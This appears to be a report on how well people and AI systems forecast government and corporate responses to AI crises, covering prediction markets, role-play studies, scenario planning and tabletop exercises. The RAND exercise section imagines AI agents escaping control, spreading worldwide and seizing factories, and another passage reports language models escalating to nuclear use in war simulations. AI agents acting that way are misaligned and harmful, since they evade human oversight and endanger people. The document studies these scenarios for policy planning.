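The most useful market for judging the forecast is a Polymarket contract on whether the government would end its ban on foreign use by June 30. Its rules, given in Struct's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026), required an official announcement that at least some foreigners could use Fable again. The June 30 announcements met that condition.

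Early trades in the contract were mostly around 30 cents, but they came from only ten people and totaled $306. By June 16 the price was 49%, with 93 traders and about $12,650 in volume, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026). A 30% forecast scores 0.49 and a 49% forecast scores 0.26, compared with 0.90 for FutureSearch's 5%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the market prices date from a week or more before June 23, when traders were also much more optimistic about Americans regaining access, and the contract required only an announcement, not actual access. Prices in markets this small can also move on a few trades. Even so, a price six to ten times as high as the author's number was a good reason to ask how foreigners might regain access early. The author could have seen, without inside knowledge, that the government might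 simply drop the order.

### Whether the order spread to other companies

FutureSearch (2026) also gave a 12% chance that another leading AI company would receive a similar order by the end of 2026, rising to 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027. A similar order meant a US government order restricting access to a model already in use, "comparable in kind" to the one against Anthropic. The number was low mainly because other companies had better relations with the government. They had agreed to voluntary testing, and reports suggested that officials had no plans to extend the controls to them.

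Two days later, it became public that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. This request does not count, because the model was not yet in use. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. It also reports that Altman told employees a limited release was "not our preferred long term model".

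The episode fits the reasoning behind the 12%. The author had noted that the number could prove too high if companies avoided orders by restricting their own models before release. But the author had introduced the number in response to the fear that government shutdowns would become routine, and called that fear "mostly misplaced". A reader who took 12% as the chance that government control would reach other companies' models would have been surprised within the week.

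The question stays open until December 31, 2026. If no comparable order arrives by then, the 12% forecast will score 0.01, and if one does, it will score 0.77. People could still disagree about whether an order is "comparable in kind", for example if it suspended one feature of a model.

### How much one case can prove

An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so the return of foreign users on July 1 doesn't by itself show that 5% was a bad estimate. Better evidence is that the 5% estimate already fitted poorly with the 29% estimate for Americans on June 23.

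The scores for the different forecasts are also not separate tests. When the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, it restored access for American and foreign users at the same time, ruled out an impasse, and left the courts no order to block. A forecaster who predicted that decision would have done well on every question, but someone who missed it could still have been good at predicting other crises.

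The ending is also weak evidence. The table gave a compromise a 50% chance, twice the 25% from an even guess among four endings, so a compromise should double a reader's odds that the table was better than guessing. The table gave a fast restoration 27%, so that ending would barely change the odds. Reliably distinguishing a forecaster whose favorite ending happens half the time from one who picks endings at random would take about 20 independent disputes with four possible endings each.

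## How accurately people and AI systems predict what governments and companies will do

Judging how well anyone predicts such decisions takes more than one dispute, and researchers have scored many thousands of forecasts about other conflicts and political events. Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, ran the tests that most resemble a response table.

### Predicting decisions in real conflicts

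Green and Armstrong gave people short descriptions of real conflicts, usually with the names disguised, and asked them to pick from a list of three to six decisions the one the parties eventually made. In one, Syria had begun filling a new dam on the Euphrates in 1975, and Iraq was threatening to bomb it. Participants had to say whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Other conflicts included a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and an artists' sit-in at a gallery.

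This is a simpler version of filling in one row, since participants picked a single option and gave no probabilities. The experiments compared five ways of doing it:

- **Novices** (students) used their own judgment.
- **Game theorists** used whatever they thought their field had to offer.
- **Experts** on conflict or forecasting used their own judgment.
- **Experts using structured analogies** listed similar past cases, and a fixed rule turned these into a forecast.
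- **Role-players**, who were also students, took the parts of the people in the conflict and negotiated with each other. Whatever they decided was the forecast.

The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were correct. It combines results from *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) and *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004).

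| Conflict | Chance | Novices | Game theorists | Experts | Experts with analogies | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Athletes' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
| Appliance sales deal | 33 | 15 | 23 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Telecom takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Factory investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
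| Iraq and Syria | 33 | 51 | 75 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

Experts who relied on their own judgment did about as well as students, and neither group did much better than guessing. The role-players were the most accurate, which most people would not have expected. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, mostly academics and students, to predict the results before seeing them, the median guess was 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

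#### Disputes about the game theorists

An earlier experiment was more favorable to game theory. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, reported 37% accuracy for game theorists, 28% for novices and 64% for role-players across six conflicts. But most of the game theorists' lead over novices came from one conflict that did not involve interaction between the parties. Without that conflict, the game theorists scored 28% and the novices 27%.

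Critics suggested that the conflicts might have been a poor fit for game theory, so Green added three more of the kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own studies. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on these, but the role-players got 63%. Game theorists with more experience did no better than the others, nor did those who spent longer on the problem. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design had favored the game theorists, though he was Green's collaborator and so not a neutral judge.

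The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. Eight conflicts are still a small sample, and only one was between governments. Role-playing also takes many people. The first experiment needed 933 participants to produce 158 forecasts.

An analyst can get something close to a probability by running a role-play several times and counting the outcomes. Across eight conflicts, the share of role-plays that reached the real decision ranged from 29% to 90%, and combining the role-plays for each conflict gave the right answer in seven. Imagining oneself in each role is not a good substitute. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) recommend having people interact, and report 60% accuracy for groups that did so across nine conflicts.

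However, a forecast is useless if nobody believes it. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator, executives at a rival company, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the new companies. According to Green, the role-players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the results, and a manager later admitted that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

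#### Making analogies do more work

Structured analogies are much cheaper. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can, rates each one's similarity to the present case from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the listed options. The organizer then uses the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. Green and Armstrong used a fixed rule for this last step because they thought experts knew useful things but were bad at combining them.

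For the hypothetical theft, an expert might list two past cases: the US government's April 2026 accusation over distillation, which they rate 7 for similarity and which led to no binding step, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which they rate 5 and which bound US companies. The rule would record this expert's forecast as "none" because the case they rated more similar led to no binding step. With several experts, the share of forecasts for each option could be a starting point for the probabilities in that row.

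Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, almost as often as the role-players. However, Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and they counted those who could think of no analogies as unaided, so part of the gain may reflect what the experts already knew. This especially matters for forecasts about a stolen AI model, since nobody has direct experience of one.

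### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita claims far better results for game theory than Green found. He uses a computer model to simulate the bargaining, rather than asking game theorists for their opinion. Specialists on the country or issue supply a few numbers about each party: the outcome it wants, its influence, and how much it cares.

This simplified example uses invented numbers to show how the inputs produce a forecast. Three parties disagree about how strictly to restrict an AI model, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (shutdown).

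| Party | Preferred strictness | Influence | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 10 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Commerce Department | 50 | 70 | 60% | 42 |
| Security agencies | 90 | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Each party's weight is its influence times its concern. The first forecast is the weighted median, the position with half the total weight on either side. Here that is Commerce's 50. The full model then simulates rounds in which the parties challenge each other and shift their positions. If a new attack raised the security agencies' concern to 100%, their weight would double to 80 and the median would rise to 90. The forecast can therefore depend heavily on one specialist's guess about how much an agency cares.

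In *Factions and Policon*, an article for the CIA's internal journal, agency analyst Stanley Feder reported that Bueno de Mesquita's model and the agency's conventional analysts were both right about 90% of the time. The model's forecasts were more specific and hit the exact outcome about twice as often. Bueno de Mesquita's supporters often cite the CIA's evaluation when they say the model is about 90% accurate. If both methods were that accurate, the figure probably depends more on the questions and the scoring than on the model.

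Many of the model's forecasts were for government and corporate clients, so outsiders cannot count the failures. It is also hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the specialists who supply the inputs. A 2006 comparison of models of European Union lawmaking found that a simple weighted average of the parties' positions did at least as well as most of the more elaborate bargaining models. Green wrote to 474 email addresses asking game theorists for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts, and none of the 18 replies contained anything substantive.

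The model may still be useful for questions whose answers fall on a natural scale, such as how strict an order will be. It is less suited to a set of options like the US executive's, because sanctioning a foreign company and taking over an American one don't fall on a single scale.

### Political forecasting

Studies of political forecasting have far more data, but their questions are less like the cells of a response table.

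| Study | Forecasts | Usual horizon | Main result | Resemblance to a sudden crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's study of experts (2005) | About 29,000 from 284 experts | Often five years or more | Experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models | Low: mostly slow political and economic change |
| Good Judgment Project (2011–2015) | More than a million, on about 500 questions | Weeks to months | Training, teamwork and good aggregation made forecasts much more accurate | Moderate: some clashes and nuclear tests, but current events |
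| Canadian intelligence (2014) | 1,514 | 59% under six months, 96% under a year | Very good calibration | Low to moderate: many questions about whether things would stay the same |

The claim that political experts predict no better than chance overstates the result of its usual source, a study by Philip Tetlock. Tetlock and colleagues later explained that the experts had little incentive to do their best, because they took part anonymously and without public winners or losers.

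The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, tested how accurate forecasts could get. Its best methods were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and did 60% better than a simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone. The 86.2% isn't comparable with the role-players' 62%, because the project's forecasters could update every day until a question closed, when the answer was often obvious, while the role-players chose once among several options.

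*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) attributes more than half of the gains in forecasting accuracy from training, teamwork and elite teams to a reduction in noise, meaning random variation in people's judgments. An analyst filling in a response table can get some of that benefit by averaging several people's estimates. New crises are harder to forecast, according to the same paper, because analysts cannot observe thousands of versions of an event like the Syrian civil war, and past crises may be only loose precedents, as the Cuban missile crisis is for Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine.

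#### Easy questions and good scores

The Canadian results look much better than Tetlock's. David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared forecasts from real intelligence reports with what happened. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) found that the forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found the same in a larger set of 2,013 quantifiable forecasts. The analysts were underconfident, so events they called likely happened even more often than their wording implied.

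An example in Policy Options (2014) shows why some of these questions may have been easy. Analysts judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Countries rarely start wars, so such forecasts are usually right. If one of 20 such questions ended in war, a forecaster who gave 10% every time would get an average Brier score of 0.05, which looks excellent, even though the forecasts did not distinguish that case from the other 19.

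Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that over half of the Canadian forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, and doubt that anyone can compare results across studies with such different questions. They also object that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict World War III would have an excellent record.

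A response table assumes the trigger has already happened, which removes much of this advantage. Once a government has accused another of stealing an AI model, "nothing will happen" is no longer a safe forecast. The closest evidence for that situation is still Green and Armstrong's study, in which 32% of unaided experts' forecasts were correct.

Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) points out that most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their analysts' forecasts are.

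### AI forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark, which includes questions about data series, such as economic statistics, and about events on prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which more often concern one-off events.

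As recently as April, superforecasters led on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July result in *Not So Fast* (2026), arguing that the AI systems are competing against human forecasts from 2024, which the Institute has to extrapolate to newer questions. The Institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) extrapolated from another trend that the best professionals were still slightly ahead of AI in July, by about six months.

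A more important criticism for response tables is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its platform questions. Forecasters can score well just by copying that price, but most cells in a response table have no market price to copy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters and found that none reliably beat the price they were given, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

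#### Contradictions between answers

An AI system can answer each question well and still produce a table that contradicts itself. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures this inconsistency using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a profit against someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. If a system gives the five options in one row of the table probabilities that total 107%, someone could sell it a bet on each option that pays $1 if that option occurs. The seller would collect $1.07 in all, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep seven cents.

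Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about events based on stock returns and measured the inconsistency of the answers by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from them. The answers were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could make the inconsistency ten times worse. A response table with linked rows has many logical connections, so an analyst using AI forecasts should check the totals and conditional probabilities by computer, though forecasts that pass these checks can still be inaccurate.

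#### AI systems playing governments

The best-known experiments with AI role-players were not designed to show whether AI role-players predict real decisions. An analyst might still want AI systems to play the governments and companies in a crisis, because role-players did so well in Green's experiments and using AI would be much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of students.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented countries. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared AI-simulated teams with teams of national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and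 China. The AI and human teams made broadly similar choices but differed significantly on particular actions.

Those models are now far out of date. Even if a current model matched the experts perfectly, that would show only that it can predict how people play a game. A better test would be to have AI systems play the parties in Green's disguised conflicts and compare their decisions with the real ones, provided the systems did not recognize the cases from their training data.

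### Evidence on conditional forecasts

Nearly all of these results come from unconditional forecasts. Very few people have evaluated the accuracy of conditional forecasts, and the FutureSearch author who forecast the end of the Fable dispute wrote that they knew of no one who had.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, commissioned one such set from the forecasting company Hypermind in 2020. Forecasters predicted five American statistics for 2022 and 2024, once assuming that Donald Trump would win the 2020 election and once assuming that he would lose. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* scored the forecasts for 2022 that assumed he would lose, as he did. Only two of the five, for the S&P 500 and GDP, were better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Forecasters expected between 100,000 and 300,000 COVID deaths, but there were about 750,000.

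The forecasts also barely depended on who won. The average forecast for the US position in the World Happiness Report was 19.9 if Trump won and 18.4 if he didn't, and the actual position was 15. The error was about twice the difference between the two forecasts, so the difference could easily have been noise. If an analyst gives a 50% chance of sanctions under one hidden cause and 45% under another, that difference could also be noise.

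Metaculus has a larger collection from its *Conditional Cup*, in which forecasters answered about 60 pairs of questions over 14 months. Each pair had one question for each outcome of a condition. Metaculus announced the winners in February 2025, but a list of winners doesn't show how accurate conditional forecasts are compared with ordinary ones.

#### What conditional trees measure

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on conditional trees is about choosing better questions and does not test accuracy. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their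 forecast of extinction.

Combining these estimates gives a question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. An event that would completely change someone's mind but almost certainly won't happen has little value. Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting sites.

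The same measure could help an analyst choose which hidden causes deserve separate rows. But it relies on how forecasters say they would react to learning the answer. They might react differently when the event happens, or react as they predicted and still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking for the first problem once questions start to resolve in 2030. It will take much longer to find out whether the forecasts of extinction are accurate.

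#### Replaying invented worlds

In a simulation, researchers can make a condition happen as often as they like, which avoids the main difficulty with scoring conditional forecasts. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a program on counterfactual forecasts, which predict what would have happened if someone had acted differently. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that little research had been done on their accuracy. Because nobody can rerun real history, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

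The most direct test of AI systems is *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), based on a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations trade, negotiate and fight. The researchers paused eight games, described each one to 24 AI models, and asked for the probability of later events. Then they revealed one true fact about what happened next and asked again. They replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point to calculate what the probabilities should have been.

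When the new fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often the wrong size, and on average the forecasts became no more accurate. The next table gives the average squared difference between the forecasts and the true conditional probabilities. The last column gives the square root of that average, which is easier to interpret.

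| Forecast after the new fact | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI model | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True overall probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the base rate, even though the base rate reflected neither the new fact nor anything particular to that game. The bottom row shows that the models' main problem was that they understood the game poorly to begin with. A forecaster who knew the correct overall probability could have ignored the new fact and still done far better than any of them.

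These results probably understate what the best systems can do, because Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it. The models also did better against this kind of baseline in a simulated epidemic. When told that part of the population would receive a vaccine, all 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But an ally's reaction to American sanctions is more like the strategy game than the epidemic.

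AI models also overestimated rare events. In a simulated city, their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the model, for events with an average probability of 1.5%. An AI model's forecast of a government takeover is therefore likely to be too high, especially since listing an option can also raise the probability a model gives it.

### How many forecasts a track record needs

It takes a long time for a forecaster to show skill at response tables. Suppose one forecaster's most likely option happens 60% of the time and another's happens 70% of the time. That difference would matter to anyone choosing between them, but luck can easily hide it. After 20 forecasts, the expected numbers of hits are 12 and 14, and either could be off by two just by chance.

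To find out whether a forecaster is the better kind, an analyst might accept a 5% risk of mistaking a 60% forecaster for a 70% one, and a 20% risk of the opposite mistake. The number of independent forecasts needed is then

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142.

The two multipliers, 1.645 and 0.842, come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 20% risks. Reducing both risks to 5% raises the number to about 243. The same arithmetic applies to calibration, so it takes about 142 forecasts of 70% to tell whether those events happen 70% of the time or only 60%. This is why small trials are rarely conclusive. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a trial that compared an AI system with the consensus on 64 live prediction markets. The trial's researchers said 64 markets were too few to distinguish their performance.

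If a team maintains 20 response tables, each with five rows and a trigger that has a 5% chance of occurring in any year, then on average one trigger occurs and five rows resolve each year. Reaching 142 would take about 28 years, and longer in practice because rows in the same table are not independent.

The team could learn faster by also writing small tables for triggers that occur every few weeks, such as the release of a new frontier model or a company's report of a security incident. Governments and companies usually respond more mildly to these events than they would to a theft. A forecaster who predicts these responses well might still do badly in a major crisis, but one who can't predict how the Commerce Department will respond to a routine release probably shouldn't be trusted to predict responses to a crisis.

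## Choosing between a response table, expert elicitation, scenario planning and crisis exercises

A team that would need decades to prove its skill at response tables might reasonably consider other methods. Scenario planning and crisis exercises are alternatives to a table, and they need time from the same people. Expert elicitation is a way to obtain probabilities, which can then be used in a table.

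| Method | What it produces | Example of the cost | Decisions it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table by one analyst | A probability for each response | One person for two days, with AI agents | Choices that cannot wait |
| Table by a panel | The same, plus a record of disagreement | Eleven people for three hours, plus preparation | Choices that someone will have to defend |
| Scenario planning | Several contrasting futures | More than 70 experts | Strategies that must last for years |
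| Crisis exercise | Gaps in plans, powers and information | Ten to 16 people for two hours, plus preparation | What to build or agree on beforehand |

### One analyst or a panel

Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model all end in numbers, so the practical choice is between a documented panel and one analyst's estimates.

One analyst is much faster than a workshop, as the Fable forecast showed. The IAPS workshop took only three hours, but the organizers first had to recruit participants and collect historical cases. A team that starts recruiting on the day of a theft could easily use up much of a 30-day window.

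Using a panel shows how much an estimate depends on the forecaster. In the earlier example, three forecasters put the chance of an order binding US companies at 4%, 8% and 40%. A reader who had consulted only one of them would not have known how widely their estimates varied.

Recording the reasoning behind an estimate matters as much as the number of people who make it, because colleagues can challenge a lone analyst's written reasoning more easily than a panel's average given without explanation. A sensible compromise is for one analyst to fill in the table and a panel to estimate only the cells that could change the decision. A six-person panel spending five minutes on each of five cells would need two and a half person-hours.

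### How scenario planning works

Scenario planners describe several contrasting futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method for times of radical uncertainty, such as geopolitical conflict or technological disruption.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows the method in use. The office, which advises British ministers, built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as AI capability and international relations, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

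The June 2026 update has six factors because it treats job losses and AI adoption as separate factors. The last column below is an addition that shows what a British official with a contingency plan for stolen weights might ask.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Question for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress has slowed, and cyberdefense mostly keeps up with attackers | Is the plan worth its cost if a stolen model does little harm? |
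| Open Frontier | Freely downloadable models nearly match private ones, and attackers are ahead | Does theft matter if anyone can download something similar? |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, and allies share safety standards | Could the allies respond together? |
| Transformation Economy | AI has displaced many workers, and the UK depends more on the US | Could London afford to disagree with Washington? |
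| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the US and China are in an arms race | Would Washington treat the theft as an act of war? |

A plan that assumes that a stolen model is rare and valuable fails in the Open Frontier scenario. The official can discover this without knowing how likely the scenario is.

The five scenarios would not work as the list of possible outcomes in a response table, because they are not mutually exclusive. The office expects the real future to combine elements of all of them. They also assume no intervention by the British government, because departments use them to test possible interventions, whereas a response table has to forecast what governments will do.

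### The case for leaving out probabilities

The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its scenarios. It argues that when even the range of possibilities is unknown, more data and calculation cannot resolve the uncertainty.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and its consequences would be enormous. The paper recommends that governments treat advanced AI the same way, and warns against planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable. A response table could encourage that mistake if readers ignore every response rated below 10%.

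The paper also shows that forecasts of AI progress have been unstable. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date by which experts expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The later survey put the full automation of labor in 2116, although the two milestones sound similar. A strategy built around one of these dates would have needed rethinking within a year.

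However, planners who leave out probabilities still judge likelihood when they decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and so does a department with a limited budget when it favors some preparations over others. Other people can dispute or score these judgments only if someone writes down the probabilities behind them. Deep uncertainty is also a weaker argument against probabilities in a response table, which covers a few named actors over a few weeks, than against probabilities about the world in 2030.

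#### Three stories about a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, which the newsletter published in July 2026, shows what happens when scenario writers add probabilities afterwards. Its staff asked how Beijing would respond once a Chinese laboratory matched Anthropic's Mythos, and wrote three stories about a fictional model, GLM 6, from the real company Z.ai:

- **Open release.** Z.ai publishes the weights within hours. Businesses adopt the model, hackers discover what it can do, and nobody can recall it. Beijing tolerates the damage but examines later models more closely.
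- **Staged access.** Ministries and important state companies get the model first and use it to find flaws in their own systems. Wider release takes months because no official wants to be blamed for what follows.
- **Secret model.** The state keeps the full version for itself, and the public gets a weakened one.

The stories explain why a government might act as it does, which a menu of options can't. For instance, the reluctant officials in the second story are a reason to add "keeps evaluating the model" to a regulator's options. An analyst working from a list of legal powers would probably miss that option.

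Four of the writers then gave their probabilities.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| **Mean** | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

This is a one-row response table with some of the usual faults. It has no "other" line, although Aqib mentions that the company might release the model without its weights, or that the Party might withdraw it after release. The row would also be hard to score, because the public ends up with a weakened model in both the second and third stories, and because Irene, who considers a secret model most likely, concedes that "we won't find out".

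The numbers are still useful because a reader who sees 15% beside 45% knows which argument to examine. The article introduces all three outcomes as plausible, which hides a serious disagreement. Jordan thinks Xi Jinping has learned that the state can't be relied on to produce breakthroughs, and so expects tighter regulation and minority state investment. Irene points to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons program.

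### How imagining a scenario changes its probability

Writing the stories first may have influenced the numbers. In his 2005 study of political experts, Tetlock asked specialists on Canada and Japan to judge the probabilities of several possible futures for those countries and to imagine in detail how each might come about. Imagining the details raised their probabilities for so many of the futures that the totals went well above 100%, even though only one could happen.

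LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, that open-minded and self-critical experts consistently forecast better than doctrinaire ones elsewhere in the study. But the scenario exercise distorted the open-minded experts' judgments more, apparently because they could see how almost anything might happen.

This is a stronger form of the unpacking effect from support theory. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but can only lower its probability. In ChinaTalk's third story, Chinese hacking frightens Paraguay into dropping its recognition of Taiwan by early 2027. The whole story must be less likely than the part about a secret model alone.

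Thinking in scenarios can also help. During the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, researchers spent less than an hour a year training some volunteers to develop scenarios and others to reason with probabilities. *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes, reports that each kind of training improved accuracy by about 10%. The scenario training included a rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, which prevents the most obvious error Tetlock found.

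The rule removes only part of the bias. The ChinaTalk writers' probabilities add up to 100%, but they gave none to outcomes that nobody wrote a story about. A team could check for this by asking a few people who haven't read the stories to fill in the same row, with "other" added as an outcome. If they give "other" 25%, the stories probably led the writers to overlook some outcomes.

### Joining scenarios to forecast questions

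*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining plausible futures with judgments of their probability. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a joint project of RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a procedure for doing this. A team writes scenarios, breaks each one down into the forces behind it and the early signs that it is happening, and turns those signs into forecast questions. It keeps the questions with the highest value of information. As forecasts change and questions resolve, the team revises the scenarios and briefs policymakers.

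In the Chinese case, one sign might be a new requirement for government testing before any model is released. Suppose forecasters think this requirement has a 20% chance of appearing by year-end if Beijing is heading for open release, 80% if it is heading for staged access, and 60% if it is heading for a secret model. Bayes' rule can then be used to update the writers' average probabilities.

| | Open release | Staged access | Secret model |
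|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |
| If the rule appears | 12% | 64% | 24% |
| If it does not | 59% | 20% | 20% |

The team would learn a lot from the answer about whether to expect an open release. The answer would be less useful for detecting a secret model, because the probability of one barely changes either way. The team would need another question for that, perhaps about restrictions on foreign travel by the company's researchers.

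This kind of combination suits organizations that already have their own planning methods. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) describes forecasting as an addition to intelligence agencies' existing techniques, including scenario planning, rather than a replacement for them. The drawback is that somebody has to maintain the questions long after the workshop ends.

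### What an exercise adds

Participants in a tabletop exercise have to agree on a response with incomplete information and little time. This tends to reveal problems that nobody notices when estimating probabilities alone. A good game improves understanding, but Schwabe (1994) warns in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming "is not a solution method".

#### The robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's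 control. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
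| Uncontrolled AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation. They also identified steps that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. Once they knew about the agents, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

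The attacker's identity belongs in the table as a hidden cause, because a single row would average together responses that contradict each other. Players in every run of the exercise also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but thought the government had little ability to do it. A response that officials would choose but couldn't carry out should get a lower probability than their preferences suggest.

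#### Why a play-through is not a frequency

If three of the four groups had recommended the same step, that would not justify writing 75% in the table, because the players were a poor sample of the people who would decide. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official and 11 analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. The players were only advising an imaginary president, at no risk to themselves.

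A dozen people in one discussion produce one joint result, so 50 players provide at most four observations. Even if each run perfectly replicated the real decision, four would be too few to estimate a probability reliably. A response with a 47% chance of emerging from each run would emerge from all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). One run shows that informed people might choose a response, which is a good reason to add it to the menu, but it provides very little evidence of how often they would choose it.

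Green got useful frequencies from role-playing experiments only by repeating each conflict many times. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a scenario.

#### Three European governments

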